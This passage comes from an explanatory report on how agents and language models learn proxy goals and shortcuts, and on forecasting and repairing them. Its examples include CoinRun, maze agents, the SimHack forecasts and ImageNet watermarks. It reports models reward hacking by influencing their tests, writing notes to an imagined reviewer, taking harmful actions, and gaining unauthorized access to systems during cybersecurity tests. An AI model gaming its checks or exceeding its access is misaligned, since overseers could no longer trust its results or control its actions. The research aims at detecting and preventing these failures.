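where *G* is the policy's average regret and *λ* its complexity. Since *n* grows faster than log *n*, regret matters more as training goes on. Suppose a proxy policy has regret *G*₁ and complexity *λ*₁, and the intended policy has lower regret *G*₂ but higher complexity *λ*₂. The learner switches from the proxy to the intended policy when

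*n* / log *n* = (*λ*₂ − *λ*₁) / (*G*₁ − *G*₂)

With a complexity gap of 10, the switch comes after about 9,100 episodes if the regret gap is 0.01, and after about 117,000 if it is 0.001. The regret gap is small when the proxy and the goal conflict on few training levels, so in that case the switch can come long after a short pilot ends.

If no level separates the two policies, the regret gap is zero and the learner never switches from the simpler one. By this reasoning, an early proxy is most likely to last when it predicts reward perfectly, as in CoinRun, and more likely to disappear when following it often reduces reward during training, as in the cheese experiment. The formula describes an idealized learner, and Elliott and colleagues say that its exact relationship to ordinary training is still unknown. The observed stages fit the theory, since regret fell sharply and estimated complexity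 rose at each transition.

Longer training may not help much in practice. In one environment from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the cheese usually sat on a dish, so agents could learn to look for the dish instead of the cheese. Training for much longer made them only slightly more robust to this proxy.

An agent's internals can also change after its behavior has settled. In every run that Elliott and colleagues studied, estimated complexity gradually fell during the final stage, although the agent kept going straight to the cheese. A designer who labeled the network's components at the start of that stage might find that some labels no longer fit by the end, even though the agent's goal was the same.

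### Proxies that need a competent agent

A proxy can also be missing from an early checkpoint because the agent cannot yet exploit it. For example, the shield-collecting agent described earlier could go wrong only after it had learned to destroy the monsters.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives indirect evidence that reward hacking in language models also increases with skill. It tested models on programming problems before and after reinforcement learning. All of them cheated less often on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, and the highest rate on the harder set was 14%. The researchers suggest that cheating was also harder there. The evidence is indirect because it compares tasks rather than checkpoints.

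*SimHack* (2026) notes that the onset of reward hacking can differ between repeated runs of the same training recipe. It defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts involve reward hacking. A checkpoint from step 100 could therefore show reward hacking in one run and not in another.

Inspecting internal features may not solve this problem, because a feature can exist long before it affects behavior. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) measured a language model's internal directions for three concepts, including shortcuts. It compared the original model with versions trained by reinforcement learning, with and without an opportunity to hack the reward. Training barely changed the directions, which kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means identical). This supports reusing a label from an early checkpoint, at least in a pretrained model. But the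 shortcut direction was there before the model had learned to hack, so its presence in a checkpoint doesn't predict hacking.

### What an early checkpoint can establish

An early checkpoint can show that a cue is easy to learn and that the training environment rewards the agent for using it. If no training level separates the cue from the goal, the designer has good reason to add levels that do before the full run, because otherwise further training will do little to make the agent abandon the proxy. If many levels already separate them, the proxy may disappear with further training alone, as it did in Elliott and colleagues' experiment. Training a little longer would be a sensible check but not a conclusive one, because in Brown and Young's agents the goals from one training stage persisted into the next.

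An early checkpoint that shows no proxy is much weaker evidence. It cannot rule out a proxy that requires more skill, one that takes many more layers or training steps to learn, or one that another random seed would have produced. Waiting until the pilot performs about as well as the planned agent reduces the first problem but removes much of the saving.

The designer can avoid some of the other differences by inspecting checkpoints of the full run itself, which have the same architecture, batch size and random seed as the final agent. If the designer stops the run at 5% of its planned length and finds a shortcut, starting again wastes only that 5%. Later checkpoints can reveal proxies that were not there at the start, though restarting at that point wastes more training.

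## Forecasting a run from other runs without looking inside

A designer can also try to predict what a planned run will learn without looking inside any network. The designer trains many runs that use little compute, records how each one behaves, and fits a simple model that predicts behavior from the details of training. The designer then uses this model to forecast how a run that has not started will behave. If the forecasts are good enough, the designer has little reason to inspect a pilot.

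### A population of maze agents

Brown and Young trained 298 small agents to find out how an agent's training history determines what it later pursues. In every episode, the agent faced a new 8 × 8 maze and got a reward for reaching an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Three colors and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps, then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. The other 190 agents trained in mazes that also contained a distractor, a second object that brought no reward.

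To measure preferences, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, some with a color or shape that no training goal had. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

Training on a single goal does not teach an agent how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score *V*, much like a chess rating, and predicted that an agent would choose object A over object B with probability

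1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ)/400))

A lead of 200 points, for example, means the agent has a 76% chance of choosing the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to three quarters of each agent's pairs predicted its choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, they identified the preferred object 89.7% of the time, averaged across agents. A designer could therefore test an agent on some of the pairs and infer most of its other preferences.

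### Color and shape

On average, shape influenced these agents' choices more than color did, whereas the agent in the earlier yellow-gem experiment mostly followed color. The two results are easier to reconcile because individual agents varied. Brown and Young's agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. The cross shape had the most influence of any feature, and black had the least. The maze walls were also black, which may be why agents with black goals relied on shape.

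Brown and Young attribute the average preference for shape to their convolutional network, since such networks tend to favor shape when they classify images. But the earlier agent also had a convolutional network, so this cannot explain why the two studies' results conflict. The studies used different objects, images and lengths of training, and neither tested which difference mattered.

The clash means that small visual details may determine which cue an agent learns. A designer who saves compute by simplifying the graphics or shrinking the images could end up with a pilot that follows a different cue from the full run. Keeping the full run's images and saving compute elsewhere would be safer. Testing the pilot on the actual objects is also more reliable than relying on a rule from another study, such as "agents follow shape".

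### Latent policy gradients

The effects of the first stage of training persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and the second goal's new feature less. For example, an agent trained on another red object before the red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross.

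Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict such effects. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, *w*, and simulates how training would change them. Each object also has a list of ten numbers, *φ*, with a 1 for its color, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The value of the object to the simulated agent is

*v* = *φ* · *Sw*

The matrix *S* determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability

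*p* = e^*v* / (1 + e^*v*)

For each stage of training, the method changes *w* in small steps to increase the objective

*J* = *p* + *τh*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

The first term represents reward. The second is largest when *p* is ½, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The slope of *J* with respect to *p* is 1 + *τ* log((1 − *p*)/*p*), which equals 1 − *τv*. Training therefore raises the goal's value, *v*, until it reaches 1/*τ*. With the fitted *τ* of 0.698, that limit is about 1.43, at which the simulated agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

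An example shows how the method accounts for earlier training. Suppose that all features start at zero and gain value at the same rate without affecting one another, and that each stage ends when the goal is worth 1. Training on a red diamond then gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to the diamond shape. A red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so a second stage with the red cross as the goal adds only 0.25 each to red and to the cross shape.

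| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In both two-stage cases, the shared feature gains value, the feature from the first stage persists, and the new feature ends up weaker than it would have been without the first stage. The order also matters, as it did for the real agents when their goals shared a feature.

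Real features gain value at different rates, so Brown and Young fitted *S*, *τ* and the starting value of *w* (57 numbers in total) to the choices of many agents at once. If *w* starts at zero, their fitted values imply that training on a red cross puts about 67% of the goal's value on its shape, compared with about 44% for a red diamond. The two real agents differ in the same direction.

The researchers tested the method on unseen kinds of training by fitting it to some agents and predicting the choices of others. The table gives the average prediction error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero for a perfect forecast.

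| Method | Random quarter of training histories held out | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same method, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

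The middle column is the closest to a pilot, because its forecasts used agents with one stage of training to predict agents that had trained for twice as long. Their error was about half that of assigning equal probabilities. The first stage clearly mattered, since forecasts based only on the last stage were much worse. The order of the stages made little difference to accuracy, so these results only weakly support the method's account of order effects.

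All the agents had the same architecture and number of parameters, so the experiment does not show whether small agents can be used to forecast large ones. The researchers also trained each agent only once, so the effects of training history cannot be separated from chance.

A more basic limit is that the researchers chose the ten features. They put the objects in random places, so location could not become a proxy. In the cheese maze, a model based only on color and shape would have missed the agent's attraction to the top right corner. The designer could add location to the features only after suspecting that it mattered.

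### Simulating the onset of reward hacking

*SimHack* forecasts the onset of reward hacking in language models, defined as the training step at which hacking first reaches half of the sampled attempts. The models are trained on programming problems with reinforcement learning. They usually make 16 attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the attempts that earn more than the average reward for that problem. An attempt can earn full reward either by solving the problem or by passing a weaker check. In one environment the model can influence this check, and in the other it can pass by fitting only the examples in the problem statement.

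Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that reward hacking depends on the course of training as well as on a badly specified reward, the usual explanation. The results in *SimHack* support this. Even with the same starting model and reward flaw, onset varied widely with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. A model that hacked more often before training could also take longer to reach onset.

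The simulator does not represent the language model's parameters. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step, it draws random attempts from these probabilities and then updates them:

*S*ₜ₊₁ ∝ *α*(*B*ₜ) ⊙ *S*ₜ + *β*(*B*ₜ)

In this formula, *S*ₜ is the table of probabilities at step *t* (not the matrix *S* used for the maze agents), *B*ₜ is the batch of sampled attempts, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The term *α* strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and *β* adds new ones. The sign ∝ means the simulator rescales the results so each problem's probabilities sum to 1. Attempts at one problem can also change the probabilities for others.

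The simulator updates log-odds instead of probabilities and smooths the changes over several steps. Each probability is proportional to its starting value times e^Δ, where Δ is the change from training. Suppose a problem starts at 20% correct, 1% hacking and 79% other, and only the Δ for hacking rises. An increase from 0 to 1 raises the hacking rate from 1% to 2.7%, but an increase from 4 to 5 raises it from about 36% to 60%. Steady reinforcement can therefore have little visible effect for a long time before hacking quickly becomes the most common outcome.

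As in the actual training algorithm, the weight of an attempt depends on the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem:

weight = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of 16 attempts earns the reward by hacking and the others all fail equally, the hack's weight is √15, or about 3.9. If seven of the others earn the same reward with correct solutions, its weight is 1. Training therefore reinforces a rare hack most strongly on problems the model can't solve. This may explain why hacking took over earlier with the easy problems first than with many other orders, since that order grouped the hard problems together later in training.

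More attempts per problem also made hacking start earlier. A hack with a 1% chance per attempt appears at least once in about 15% of groups of 16 attempts and about 47% of groups of 64.

### Forecasts for a larger model

For its main test, *SimHack* fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, all using one training recipe. It then forecast when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, with 100 simulated runs for each. It also trained the larger model ten times with each recipe. To see how well real runs predict one another, it repeatedly used five of the ten runs to forecast the other five.

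| Measure | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Error score for the 20th percentile of onset (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

A simulation can forecast onset better than real runs can, because onset varies so much from run to run. The median of five real runs is a noisy estimate, while 100 simulated runs average out much of the chance variation.

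The averages include one recipe for which both methods had no error. It used a lower learning rate, and hacking probably never became dominant in its runs. The researchers recorded the last step as the onset for such runs. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The rank correlations were calculated from only eight recipes. The simulator was also barely better at predicting the 20th percentile, the step by which hacking has taken over in a fifth of runs. That figure may matter more than the median to a designer who wants to stop before hacking becomes likely.

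The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49. Five real runs for each of the eight recipes would take about 1,960 GPU-hours. However, the forecast also depends on the larger model's starting behavior, so the simulator needs 1,024 attempts by that model at each of 992 problems before training. That is more than a million attempts, about as many as 17 average training runs in the dataset produced, though these attempts don't require updating the model.

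The researchers used the simulator to choose four promising orders for the training problems and tested them in real runs. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the models wrote 4.7% more correct code before it began. The simulator also ranks problems by how strongly hacking on them spreads to others. The worst problems were not simply those with the most failures, so a designer can use this ranking to decide which training data to examine first.

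### Known hacks and unknown proxies

The simulator can predict when a known hack will take over, but not which unknown proxy a model will learn, because it only forecasts behavior in categories chosen in advance. If a model hacks in a way the detector misses, the attempt counts as "other", or as "correct" if it passes all the tests. By the same standard, the CoinRun agent's runs to the wall on ordinary levels would count as correct. The simulator also learns separate effects for each training problem, so the planned run must use the same pool of problems.

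Even a known hack can be too rare to measure before training. If its probability is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, 1,024 attempts at a problem have only about a 10% chance of including it. When no hack appears, the simulator uses a small positive probability instead of zero, and the value used may affect the forecast.

EleutherAI has studied whether importance sampling can measure such rare hacks, and whether changes in the estimated rate predict later hacking. The method draws texts from a distribution *q* in which hacks are common and corrects for how unlikely the model is to produce them. If the model produces text *x* with probability *π*(*x*), then

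hacking rate = average of *π*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all samples, counting samples without a hack as zero

EleutherAI says this is difficult because many different texts can contain a hack. If *q* seldom produces some of them, the estimate will usually be too low. The method also needs a definition of hacking, so it can't discover an unknown proxy.

### Reading the start of a run

One can predict the rest of a run from its beginning instead of simulating the run before it starts. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how well language models do this. They collected 682 real training runs and showed 11 models the first 20% of each, along with its settings, a description and excerpts of its code. The models then predicted the rest of the loss or reward curve.

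Zhao and colleagues scored the forecasts by skill, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than repeating the last observed value. On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62. Reward curves were much noisier, and the best scores fell to 0.43 for language models and 0.13 for curve-fitting programs. A skill of 0.43 means the typical error is still 57% of the error from assuming no further change. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on reward curves, which is worse than assuming no change.

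When Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the full curves of three related runs, its error in forecasting loss curves fell by 39%. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model to make forecasts, but its skill on reward curves fell from −0.08 to −0.64 as they added more public runs to its training data.

A description of an upcoming change can help predict a run's final loss even when the loss curve so far does not. In one experiment, some runs included a code change that took effect only after the observed part of training. Two language models read descriptions of the runs and correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead when observation ended was right only 46% of the time.

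Warnings of failure were much less reliable. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general monitor caught only 41% of failing runs.

Even a perfect forecast of reward would not reveal a proxy goal like the CoinRun agent's. Forecasting a goal requires test levels where the possible goals lead to different behavior, as in Brown and Young's mazes with pairs of objects.

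### What laboratories described in 2026

OpenAI described something close to a pilot in August 2026. It was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it carried out "smaller-scale training and evaluations" to assess the model's behavior and test its safeguards. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, a broader aim than searching a small model for proxy features.

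According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated tools check all of the company's training environments before and during training. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. The review was imperfect, partly because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

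Some problems became visible only in the full run. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A designer could use the same remedy after inspecting checkpoints of a full run.

Anthropic also deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments that it knew a model could exploit. In simulations, the trained model would take harmful actions to succeed at its tasks. The experiment shows what can happen when known flaws stay in training, but it is not a way to find new ones.

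In another case, Anthropic used a smaller model to investigate misbehavior it had already found in Claude 4. A scaled-down version of its alignment training reduced the misbehavior only slightly, and progress stopped early. This helped the company trace the problem to training data that was mostly ordinary chat and had no tasks in which the model used tools. However, the researchers already knew which behavior to measure.

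After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It then added tests for the behavior that had caused the incidents.

### What inspection would have to add

In Brown and Young's mazes, inspection could improve only slightly on the behavioral forecast. Fitting latent policy gradients to all the agents gave an average error of 0.151, and fitting a value for every color and shape directly to each agent's choices reduced it only to 0.125. An inspector who could read these values perfectly from the networks would therefore reduce the error by about 18%, but would need the finished agents, whereas the behavioral method needs only their training histories.

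Inspection could help more when the forecaster's list of features is incomplete. A fair test would give an inspector and a behavioral forecaster the same pilot agents, level generator and amount of compute, without telling either about the proxy. Both would then predict what the fully trained agent does in new levels. In the cheese maze, the inspector would have an advantage if they found the agent's attraction to the corner in the network before the forecaster thought to test location.

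This comparison should include the compute used by behavioral tests. Testing one of Brown and Young's agents on all 276 pairs takes 27,600 episodes, or up to 5.5 million steps, compared with 3 million for one stage of training. Inspection could save compute if it narrowed the list of objects to test. It might also reduce the number of pilots needed, but one pilot is not enough to measure how much the result varies between random seeds.

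An internal measurement would help forecast reward hacking only if it improved a forecast that already uses the training recipe and the starting hacking rate. It would need to distinguish runs that will soon start hacking from runs that behave the same way now but won't. Finding a direction related to hacking is not enough, because such a direction can exist before a model learns to hack. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not improve predictions of natural behavior.

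## Turning an internal feature into something to randomize

Suppose a designer inspects a pilot agent and finds a suspicious feature, such as one that responds to the end wall. The designer can't randomize the feature itself, because it exists only inside the pilot's network. Instead, the designer has to find a setting of the level generator that keeps the feature from predicting reward.

### From a feature to a generator setting

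The procedure has seven steps, illustrated here with the CoinRun wall:

1. Label the feature. The CoinRun team labeled one of theirs "long left-facing wall".
2. State the cue as a rival goal. An agent that relies on the wall may be heading for the wall instead of the coin.
3. Build levels in which the rival goal and the intended goal require different behavior, such as levels with the coin far from the wall.
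4. Test the pilot on these levels.
5. Find the generator setting that ties the cue to the goal. In CoinRun this is the coin's position.
6. Vary that setting and retrain the pilot.
7. Retest the pilot on the levels from step 3, and on levels that separate the goal from other cues.

The test in step 4 needs careful scoring because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on solving goal misgeneralization in the game, trained a standard agent with the same number of levels and steps as Koch and colleagues. When the coin was moved, the agent still collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, which a designer could mistake for partial success. It is more informative to count the levels where the agent reaches the end without the coin, and to count deaths separately.

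Step 5 requires the most judgment. Moving the goal is usually better than removing the cue. If the suspicious feature responds to the wall, moving the coin separates it from the wall, the right-hand end and any other sign that the level is ending. If the wall were just removed from some levels, "move right" would still lead to the coin, so training would not push the policy to change. A finding about the wall could therefore lead to the right repair even if the policy's actual proxy was a direction.

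Varying other features doesn't help. The original CoinRun already has 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground and 5 characters, according to *Network Randomization* (2019). The coin is at the far right in all 1,020 combinations.

Designers can also list cues and matching settings before training. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching for information. Its task generator guards against four shortcuts. For example, a single clue may leave only a few possible answers, so the agent can ignore the other clues. The generator counters this by choosing more generic facts and wording the clues less specifically. If one search result supports several clues, the generator draws on more sources. Inspecting a pilot agent could add cues to such a list.

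### The watermark shortcut in ImageNet

An example from image classification covers most of these steps. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the center. Heat maps of a trained ResNet-50 network highlighted the watermark. No carton image in the validation set has the watermark, and the network recognized only 48% of those images, compared with 76% of all validation images.

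Heat maps can highlight a cue that a network doesn't use, so the researchers tested the cue directly. They added a transparent watermark to every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The added watermark had different words from those in the training images, so the network was responding to the presence of a watermark, not to particular text. The result also suggested varying watermarks in training, and the researchers designed a method that adds them to training images at random.

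All 19 models in the main comparison recognized cartons better when the watermark was present, by between 8 and 52 points, though some larger models depended on it less. Several had trained on other large image collections, at least one of which also contains watermarked cartons. In this case, finding the cue in a small network would have been a useful warning about much larger ones.

### Moving the coin in some of the training levels

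CoinRun provides the clearest test of the repair. Koch and colleagues trained separate agents with the coin placed randomly 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the time, then tested them all with the coin always placed randomly. They recorded a failure of goal when an agent reached the end of the level without the coin, and a failure of competence when it died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end.

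Koch and colleagues charted the failure rates without stating the numbers. Goal failures became less common as the share of random placements grew, with a sharp fall at 2%. Koch (as jbkjr) and Langosco also wrote a blog post about the study, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), where a reader discussing the chart estimated that random placement in 2% of levels had cut these failures to about a third. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, which is too strong if a third of the failures remained.

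An agent could ignore the coin in those levels and lose very little reward. If it misses the coin in 41% of the levels where the coin has moved, moving the coin in 2% of levels lowers its average reward by only about 0.08 points per level (0.02 × 0.41 × 10).

The agent still had many chances to learn from these levels. Each attempt at a level lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a run of 200 million steps includes at least 200,000 attempts. At least 4,000 of them would have had the coin in a random place.

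Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of positions where the coin could appear. When it could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The training levels therefore only had to make running to the end an unreliable way to get the coin, without including every position the agent would meet later.

A designer can't assume that 2% of levels, or 20% of the range, will be enough elsewhere. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, location remained a proxy until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. In the minimax regret study, ordinary training needed different shares of levels for different proxies, between about 1% and 10%. Generating levels takes little compute, so it makes sense to vary the goal's position in a far larger share of levels than the smallest that worked for the pilot.

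Varying the coin's position more may have a downside. The reader who estimated the fall at 2% also noticed that failures of competence became more frequent. He suggested that the agent might learn from a few moved coins that it must do more than run right, but not yet have the skill to do so. The way the researchers counted failures could also explain some of the increase. If a coin is hard to reach, an agent that runs past it to the end counts as a failure of goal, while one that dies trying to get it counts as a failure of competence.

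A designer could distinguish these explanations by running the retrained agent on standard levels. If it dies more often there than before, it has probably become less skilled. If it dies more often only when the coin has moved, some coins may be harder to reach.

### Habits of action

The habit of moving right doesn't correspond to anything on the screen, so an inspector who labels visual features won't find it. The agent may have this habit if its action probabilities favor moving right when averaged over many unrelated images, or when the inspector sets a layer's activations to zero. Another check is how well a policy scores when it cannot see the screen. Cobbe and colleagues' blind CoinRun policy earned half the available points, so a fixed habit was worth learning.

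To discourage a habitual action, the designer has to vary whatever makes it work. In CoinRun, the character always starts at the far left, so even a randomly placed coin is to its right. An agent that begins every level by moving right loses nothing, and the moved-coin test doesn't show whether it would go left for a coin.

Mirrored levels would test this, but the agent has never practiced jumping over a saw from right to left. If the agent died, the designer couldn't tell whether it had the wrong goal or lacked the skill. A fairer test would start the character a little way into an ordinary level and put the coin a few steps behind it on flat ground.

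### Features that mix several cues

One internal feature may respond to several things. The CoinRun team's "buzzsaw or platform" direction often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby, and their coin direction also responded to the square that showed the character's speed. The designer has to treat each cue as a separate hypothesis. For the coin direction, the cues are the coin, the long wall and the speed square. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight kinds of test image.

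The number of combinations doubles with each additional cue, so ten cues give 1,024. Testing only pairs of cues reduces this to 45 comparisons, but it can miss an effect that requires three cues together.

One property of a task can also create two shortcuts. In *FORT-Searcher*, an exact quotation in a question may narrow the answers to a few candidates, and it gives the agent something to search for immediately. Making the other clues vaguer would not remove either shortcut if the quotation stayed.

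### Cues that the generator cannot vary

Sometimes the generator has no setting for the factor that matters. CoinRun's generator did not vary the coin's position, so Koch and colleagues had to modify the game. With photographs, researchers can paste objects onto new backgrounds or add a watermark. Recordings of people or robots are much harder to alter without making them look unnatural.

A designer may also be able to build suitable levels but not know how to reward the agent in them. *CoinRun* describes a method for this situation called the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). The agent trained on standard levels, then continued learning on levels with the coin moved, without any reward information there. The paper reports that the agent generalized to the correct goal. The method still requires levels where the coin is away from the end.

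If no such levels are available before deployment, the agent can't learn the difference from training. The minimax regret study cites work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, where asking carries a penalty. In a language model, a designer could instead ablate the feature, as in the experiment with the biographies of professors and nurses.

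### When a repair increases reliance on another shortcut

Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut may make it rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues call this the Whac-A-Mole problem. To study it, they built UrbanCars, a set of artificial scenes that each show a car on a background with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks.

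In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object. An urban car, for example, usually appears in an alley beside a fire hydrant or a stop sign. The two cues vary independently, which gives these shares of the training images:

| Background | Object | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the car | Matches the car | 90.25% |
| Does not match | Matches the car | 4.75% |
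| Matches the car | Does not match | 4.75% |
| Does not match | Does not match | 0.25% |

Suppose inspection reveals a background feature, and the designer balances the backgrounds. The object still predicts the correct label 95% of the time. Before the repair, a network that used the background was already right on most images, so it had less to gain from learning the object. Now that the background no longer helps, learning the object is the easiest way to reduce errors. Retesting with unusual backgrounds alone would not reveal this problem.

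In UrbanCars, the worst group is normally the one where neither the background nor the object matches the car, so worst-group accuracy doesn't show which cue caused the errors. The researchers therefore measured the drop in accuracy separately for unusual backgrounds, unusual objects and both together. The validation and test sets contained equal shares of every combination.

"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" reports that many methods designed to reduce one shortcut increased reliance on another, in both UrbanCars and ImageNet. The watermark results are mixed for one such method, which trains on images with altered textures and is meant to keep a network from relying on texture. With this training, adding the watermark raised ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 52 points instead of 40, which suggests more reliance on the watermark. But it lowered overall accuracy by 17.3 points instead of 26.7, which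 suggests less. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the difference for cartons amounts to six images.

Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, alters the training images in a different way for each shortcut. They report that it reduces reliance on several shortcuts at once without this problem. It doesn't need shortcut labels for each image, but the designer has to know how many shortcuts there are and what kind each one is. In their tests, methods that didn't use this information did worse.

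The problem also matters for language models. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) surveys the shortcuts that language models use when they learn from examples in a prompt. It lists how shortcuts affect one another as a subject for future research, and notes that unknown shortcuts make this harder to study. In BLOCK-EM, a related example from fine-tuning, misalignment returned through other features after researchers penalized the original ones.

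Moving the goal reduces this risk because it breaks several correlations at once, but it doesn't break correlations with the goal's appearance. A CoinRun agent trained with the coin in random places could still be looking for anything yellow. To find out, the designer would also need to test the agent with yellow objects that are not coins.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Minimax regret training doesn't require anyone to name the cue. While the agent trains, a second process, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, where the agent's average return falls far short of the best possible. If the agent pursues a proxy, these should include levels where the proxy leads it away from the goal.

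*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares this with ordinary training in two theorems. In a distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall more than *C* short of the best return for the true goal. In every other level, any behavior that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Let *α* be the share of distinguishing levels in training, *β* their share in deployment, and *ε* the most by which the training method may leave the agent short of the best result.

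The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return, and assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than *βC* short of the best return there. This can happen because the agent loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most *α*. With *α* = *ε* = 0.01, *β* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.5, the agent loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in deployment.

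The second theorem concerns minimax regret. Any agent whose worst-case regret is within *ε* of the smallest achievable value falls at most *ε* short of the best return in deployment, whatever *α* and *β* are. The proof is short if the agent can observe which level it is in. A policy that plays every level optimally has no regret, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent within *ε* of zero has regret of at most *ε* in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels.

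The first theorem shows only that ordinary training can fail, so it is compatible with the large improvement in CoinRun when just 2% of coins were placed randomly. The second theorem assumes that training comes close to the optimum, which real methods may not do. Its guarantee also becomes weaker if the adversary misses the worst levels or if, as in CoinRun, the agent can't see the whole level.

Using regret instead of low reward keeps the adversary from concentrating on impossible levels. If walls enclose the cheese, every agent gets zero reward but also has zero regret. The study shows that training for the highest worst-case reward can still produce goal misgeneralization when even the best policy earns little in some levels.

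### Experiments with minimax regret

The researchers tested the method in three kinds of maze. In training, the first usually had cheese in a corner, the second usually had cheese on a dish, and the third usually had more chests than keys. Every test level came from a generator that mostly produced distinguishing levels. For keys and chests, this meant 10 keys and 3 chests instead of the usual 3 keys and 10 chests.

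They compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversary, both of which store high-regret levels and reuse them. Robust prioritized level replay takes its levels only from the generator. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions that produce high regret.

In the keys and chests maze, agents from ordinary training pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of levels were distinguishing, the same share as in the corner maze. The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. ACCEL did best when it calculated the highest possible return exactly, and was robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

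Exact regret is rarely available outside simple mazes. A more practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. This estimate can miss the worst failures. Suppose a level has three chests worth one point each, and the agent has never opened more than one. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is 2. In the keys and chests maze, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

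The adversary is also limited to the changes the designer allows. When *α* was zero, ACCEL could help only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. This meant the designer had to let it move the cheese, even without naming cheese position as the proxy. The reward also had to be correct in the unusual levels, where a designer may not have checked it.

Inspection could help the designer choose which edits to allow the adversary. If inspecting a CoinRun pilot agent revealed a wall feature, the designer could let the adversary move the coin away from the wall, and the adversary would determine how often. If the generator already moved the coin occasionally, minimax regret training might correct the proxy without inspection.

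## Inspecting reward models before policy optimization

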